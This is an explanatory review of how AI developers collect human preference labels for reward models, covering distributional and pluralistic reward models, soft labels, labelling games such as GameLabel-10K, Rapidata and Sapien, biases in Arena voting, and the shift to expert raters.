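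Zhang and colleagues found that distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number, were better at telling pairs that divided raters from pairs that didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ordinary models scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, while a model that predicted an average and a spread scored 0.62 and 0.58. That model was also just as good as the ordinary ones at predicting which reply people chose. A developer who used it to find pairs that divide raters would still misjudge many pairs.

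Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread to make a reward model less likely to prefer harmful replies. They trained reward models on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies. An ordinary model preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. One of their distributional models did so 13.4% of the time when they judged each reply by the bottom of its range of scores. That model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

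However, choices between two replies can't fully determine the spread of their scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.52 between the average scores with a combined spread of 1 predicts a 70–30 split, and so does a gap of 1.05 with a spread of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes using rough ratings of single replies, such as good, normal or bad, to determine the spread.

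*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several weighted reward models instead of one. The set is chosen so that if 70% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, models with 70% of the total weight score A higher. The developer then trains a language model on each reward model, and can show users several replies, let them choose a model, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close to matching the raters, even without models that represent extreme views. In their experiments, such sets matched the raters' splits better than the best possible single reward model could.

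This method doesn't need to know who gave each label, but it can't discover which groups of people exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two replies can't reveal the different types of rater behind them, and that this requires rankings of three or more. Developers can also find groups using datasets like PRISM, which link each person's scores, and then train a reward model for each group. Halpern and colleagues object that people's preferences change with the context, that people with the same recorded traits can disagree sharply, and that small groups may supply too little data.

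A simpler approach is to train on soft labels, which record how the labellers split (e.g. 0.7 for A) instead of which option won. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this suits models that already express their predictions as probabilities. Recent results from two related tasks, neither involving reward models, are mixed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech, found that soft labels brought no significant improvement on posts that divided the labellers. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that they brought predictions closer to the labellers' judgements on contested comments but further away on unanimous ones.

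All these methods need raters who report what they prefer. If everyone who prefers B reports A, the soft label for A will be 1, and every reward model in a set will score A above B.

### The case for consensus labels

Many developers want one model with one default behaviour, and they have good reasons to prefer consensus labels. For example, they may want raters to apply the developer's standards instead of their own tastes. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told raters to penalise replies in the wrong language and to check that code had enough comments. A rater who ignores such an instruction has made a mistake, and discarding outliers will often remove it. The resulting reward models scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, a test of AI judges, and beat earlier models by about ten points on both JudgeBench and RM-Bench. The project's filtering can't explain all of that gain, since the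 project also used specialist raters and more varied tasks.

*RLTHF* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It trained a reward model on all the human labels in two datasets, then reversed the labels that conflicted with the model's predictions, between 20% and 25% of the total. Language models trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals. The paper concludes that the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced. That is plausible, but the result could also arise if the reversals moved the labels towards popular taste and the evaluation favoured that taste.

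However, the reply that most people like best isn't always the one that most people would accept. In the example with the joke, a developer looking for a safe default would want B, which ranks first with sincere labels but not with matched ones. Some developers also want a model to refuse a request if any users think it should, or to ask what an ambiguous request means. They need to know which replies divide people, and consensus labels don't show this.

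A developer who wants consensus labels can collect sincere ones and filter them afterwards, as Wang and colleagues did. If the filter turns out to remove tastes as well as mistakes, the developer still has the original answers. An agreement reward changes the answers before anyone records them, so the developer can't recover the sincere ones.

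## Do the gains in motivation carry over to rating AI outputs?

The clearest advantage of labelling games is that people enjoy them enough to play unpaid, which could save developers a lot of money. But as of 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which a cooperative game collected labels for a reward model. The closest cases are mostly games without partners and websites where people vote on AI replies for free. They show that people will make huge numbers of quick judgements about pictures for almost no pay. There is much less reason to think that people would carefully read long or technical replies for fun, and developers increasingly hire experts to rate those.

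### Labelling images instead of watching adverts

In *GameLabel-10K*, Zhou (2024) added preference labelling to Armchair Commander, a phone game about historical wars. Players of games like this can often watch an advert in exchange for in-game currency. Zhou replaced some of the adverts with pairs of AI-generated images, and players picked the image that better matched a written prompt.

Some pairs were gold questions, in which one of the images came from a different prompt. New players started with these and saw fewer of them if they did well. Players earned currency for accuracy on the gold questions, and those who did badly went back to watching adverts permanently. The game was not cooperative. Players earned nothing for matching each other, so they had no reason to hide an unusual taste.

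In three weeks, 188 players gave over 16,000 answers. About 6,000 were to gold questions, leaving just under 10,000 preference labels. Zhou estimates the cost at about $8 in lost advertising revenue, or less than a tenth of a cent per label. This estimate excludes the work of building the system and any harm to the game from handing out extra currency, but paid raters would still cost far more.

The labels were noisy. Players averaged 74% on the gold questions, but Zhou removed the worst players early, so the average label came from someone who scored 83%. Players who paid attention about two-thirds of the time and guessed otherwise would score about 83%, since guessing gives 50%. With that much guessing, a 70–30 split between two images among attentive players would be recorded as about 63–37, and the Bradley–Terry gap would shrink from 0.85 to 0.54. A developer could use the gold questions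 to correct for this.

Other errors were probably systematic. Players struggled with obscure celebrities, historical figures and unfamiliar art styles, and many people could make the same mistakes about these. Zhou also suspects that many players did not read the prompts closely, and proposes a timer to stop them from answering too fast.

Zhou then trained the image model on the images that players had preferred. The retrained model followed prompts better, but its pictures looked worse. Training the model on its own images caused a similar loss of quality, so the labels probably didn't cause it. Zhou shows the improvement through example pictures, not measured scores, and did not train a reward model or ask paid raters about the same pairs. The experiment is good evidence that game players can supply cheap labels, but it doesn't show how those labels compare with ordinary ones.

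The company Rapidata offers app users a similar trade on a much larger scale. According to the company's own figures in VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*, it reaches 15 to 20 million people through apps such as Duolingo and Candy Crush, and 50–60% of users choose a rating task over a video advert. This suggests that many users like rating better than adverts, but not that they enjoy it.

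The scale helps reveal minority tastes. Rapidata's Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) report in *Finding the Subjective Truth* that they collected more than 2 million votes on AI-generated images within a few days, from 144,292 people in 145 countries. Each pair received 26 votes on each question. If 70% of people prefer image A, the standard error with 26 votes is about 9 percentage points, so the data can show roughly how divided people are.

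### Games with text, teams or consensus

People will also play games that consist of text. Facebook ran a fantasy role-playing game to collect dialogue for its chatbots, and GamesBeat's *Facebook gamifies data collection to boost conversational AI* reports that each utterance cost a fifth as much as it would have through crowdsourcing. However, the players only wrote the dialogue and didn't judge it.

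*Rushes* (2026) comes closer to collecting preferences. In its six games, 8,167 people read AI-generated stories and made 44,226 choices about what should happen next. Choosing is part of the fun, so players have little reason to rush. But choosing to send the hero into a burning building doesn't mean the player thinks that option is better written or more helpful. *Rushes* describes its data as showing what engages people, and training a general-purpose assistant to maximise engagement is risky.

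*Crowd-SFT* (Sotiropoulos, Valapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding people as teams. Users are divided into groups, and each group trains its own copy of a language model. The copy closest to an expert's target becomes the starting point for the next round, and all members of a group earn the same points, based on how well their copy did. The method trains the language model directly, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues think it could be adapted to reward models. They tested the points system on simulated users whose tastes came from a dataset of film preferences. Simulated users don't get bored or try harder for their team, so the test couldn't show whether team rewards motivate people.

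The labelling company Sapien has gone further towards paying people for agreement. In *Proof of Quality*, its chief executive, Stone (2026), describes a system in which reviewers stake their own money and judge work without seeing each other's answers. They gain money if they match the reviewers' consensus and lose some if they don't. Stone recommends the system for preference data, among other things, and argues that hiding the answers stops reviewers from just agreeing with the majority. Hiding the answers does prevent copying, but a reviewer who expects 70% of the others to choose A can still guess the consensus, and one who prefers B risks losing money by saying so.

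Sapien reports that in its first pilot on real product data, the system found all nine errors among 250 labels for automotive training data. Each of those labels was either right or wrong, so the pilot didn't test the system on preferences.

### Unpaid votes on Arena

The largest source of unpaid preference labels is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Voters earn no points for agreeing with each other, and they vote to give their opinion of answers to their own questions.

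By mid-2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million visitors a month, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. It had also hosted more than 700 million conversations, or between eight and nine for every vote. Some of those conversations may not have asked for a vote, but the ratio suggests that most people come for the free AI models rather than because they enjoy rating them. OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, also relied on volunteers and encouraged them with leaderboards. So developers can get people to rate text without paying them or pairing them with partners.

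Critics question what makes replies win votes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed over 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They controlled for which models wrote the replies and for many features of the text at once. The table shows how much a reply's chances of winning improved when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The last column applies this to two replies that would otherwise be equally likely to win.

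| Feature of the reply | Increase in the odds of winning | Share of votes, up from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | 8.3% | 52.0% |

These effects are small for any one vote, but they add up over thousands. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for all the features they measured, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. But the adjusted ranking did not match outside tests of ability any better than the original did. A longer reply may be more complete, and bold text may help a reader find the answer, so some of what looks like bias may be good judgement.

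Bold text mattered much less when users had asked more than one question before voting, though only about 11% of votes fell into this group. People who spend longer with a model may rely less on appearances. But users choose whether to continue, so the difference could also come from the kinds of people or questions involved.

Volunteers' standards can also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Returning voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. In 2024, though, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is reassuring for preference labels,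 which usually record only which reply is better.

A different criticism concerns the companies whose models compete on the site. *Why Machines Will Still Not Rule the World* (2026) summarises findings from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one, and that makers of proprietary models received more of Arena's data than others. A company with that data can tailor its models to the voters. The votes may still be sincere, but a model that wins them is not necessarily better at anything else.

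### Seconds for a picture, minutes for a reply

Comparing two text replies takes much longer than judging a picture. Rapidata's participants spent an average of 12.5 seconds on a session of up to three comparisons, so some comparisons took little more than four seconds. *DxHF* (2025) describes how a rater of text has to understand the conversation, read both replies and weigh several differences between them. At 240 words a minute, just reading two 300-word replies takes two and a half minutes, long enough for an average pair of ESP Game players to agree on nearly ten picture labels.

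A cooperative game would make the wait worse. Both players have to finish before either learns whether they matched, so a fast reader has to wait for a slow one, and a slow reader feels pressure to hurry. Players in the Singapore experiment complained about this pressure even though they were only typing words for pictures. Picture This warns that quick play suits images better than documents.

Players in a hurry will look for shortcuts. Lambert mentions prefix bias, in which the beginning of a reply has too much influence on people's preferences. Length and formatting are also visible at a glance, and a confident tone is easier to notice than a wrong fact. When a game rewards agreement and has a time limit, these shortcuts save time and help players agree, since other hurried players are likely to use them too.

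Designers can slow players down. Rapidata makes people wait five seconds if they answer faster than a set minimum, and shows prompts one word at a time so that users read them. A delay works well for pictures, since people can see most of a picture in a few seconds, but less well for text, because a player can wait without reading. Small phone screens also make outputs harder to compare. When Zhou showed four images at once, players couldn't make out details such as warped hands, and two long replies side by side would be at least as hard to compare.

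Raters can't judge some replies by careful reading alone. They may need to run a program or check a legal citation, and the earlier comparison between trained annotators and the general public suggests that expertise makes a large difference. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are even harder to judge from the result. Whether an agent completed its task and how often it made things up are questions of fact, which preference votes are a poor way to settle. Arena has added a separate service for agents that Angelopoulos says can measure both.

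### Who would play, and for how long

A few enthusiasts usually do most of the work in a labelling game. In Zhou's experiment, 16 of the 188 players did nearly half of it, and one of them labelled over 2,000 images. Players gave an average of 87 answers each, with a standard deviation of 194. If each player has a consistent taste, data this uneven are about as informative about the players' tastes as data from

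$$\frac{188}{1+(194/87)^2} \approx 31$$

players who all contribute equally. Suppose that 70% of players prefer one style of image and 30% prefer another. With equal contributions from all 188, the standard error on the 70% would be about 3 percentage points. With these contributions, it is about 8. A limit on labels per player would help, but it would turn away the keenest volunteers.

The players may also differ from the people who will use the AI model. Zhou thinks players of a historical war game probably know more history than other gamers, which would help with some prompts. These players may also have unusual tastes. Rapidata's participants came from far more places, but young people were overrepresented. Prizes and adverts might attract people who wouldn't rate replies for fun, but they also attract people who want to finish as fast as possible.

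Cooperative games also need enough players online at once. *Train the Spire* (2026), which describes a game for labelling eye-tracking data, points out that multiplayer games are hard to get started when there are too few people to pair. Designers can use recordings of earlier players as partners, as the ESP Game did, but they first need people to play and be recorded.

Recordings are much less useful for preference labels. A photograph stays the same for years, so an old recording of someone labelling it still works. But developers want labels on replies from the model they are currently training, or a closely related one, and Lambert warns that data which arrive too late often go to waste. New replies have no recordings, so each pair of replies needs two live players. If the replies concern medicine or programming, both players also have to know the subject, because agreement between people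 who don't understand the replies is worth little.

Even with simple tasks and large audiences, the early games did not run indefinitely. Google closed its version of the ESP Game in 2011. The closure doesn't prove that players had lost interest, but a developer who depends on volunteers needs new ones to keep arriving.

Players can now also ask a chatbot for the answer. Stone raises the possibility that labellers go along with a model's opinion to finish faster. An agreement reward would encourage this, because two players who consult the same chatbot would nearly always match. Random pairing wouldn't prevent it, and gold questions wouldn't catch it if the chatbot can answer those too. People who play purely for fun have little reason to cheat this way, but a prize or leaderboard could give them one. The developer would then be collecting an AI's preferences, which it could get more cheaply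 by asking the AI directly.

### What developers now pay people to do

Companies that develop AI models are spending heavily on human expertise. The Next Web (2026) reports that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion by April, and that its rival Mercor also passed $1 billion. Sacra's *Human Evaluation Enables Trustworthy AI* describes both as built around people with academic credentials, while Scale and Surge rely more on very large numbers of contractors. The revenue covers many kinds of training work, so it isn't a measure of spending on preference labels. It does suggest that developers' main difficulty isn't finding people who would rate replies for less money. A game that makes rating more enjoyable could lower the price of a label, but it can't give players expertise in a subject such as chemistry.

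AI models have taken over some of the easier work. Lambert says many teams new to reinforcement learning from human feedback skip human labels and use AI feedback or an existing reward model, because collecting their own data is expensive and complicated. It is unknown how far the leading developers have done the same.

Sapien's recent history suggests the same. The company once advertised that it had gamified labelling to make the work feel like play. After 195 million tasks, it says it learned how hard it is to measure quality reliably at that scale. It now also promotes a method in which ten experts define good work, and their answers are used to test AI judges that then review up to 100 million items.

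In her review *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, Singh (2026) agrees that human feedback is scarce and hard to collect. To get more out of it, she suggests asking people for rubrics, which are written standards that an AI judge can apply to many replies, and using computer models of human decisions as substitutes for people. She does not discuss games.

Games seem most promising for questions of taste, such as which picture looks better or whether a synthetic voice sounds natural. Anyone can answer these in seconds, and a wide range of players is an advantage. But a developer who wants to know what ordinary users like may not need to ask them. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 people as they read AI replies, and used webcams to track where they looked. Adding this information raised a reward model's accuracy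 from 55% to 64%. The sample was small and many users would object to the webcam, but people who are only reading have no partner to match or points to win, which could otherwise bias the data.
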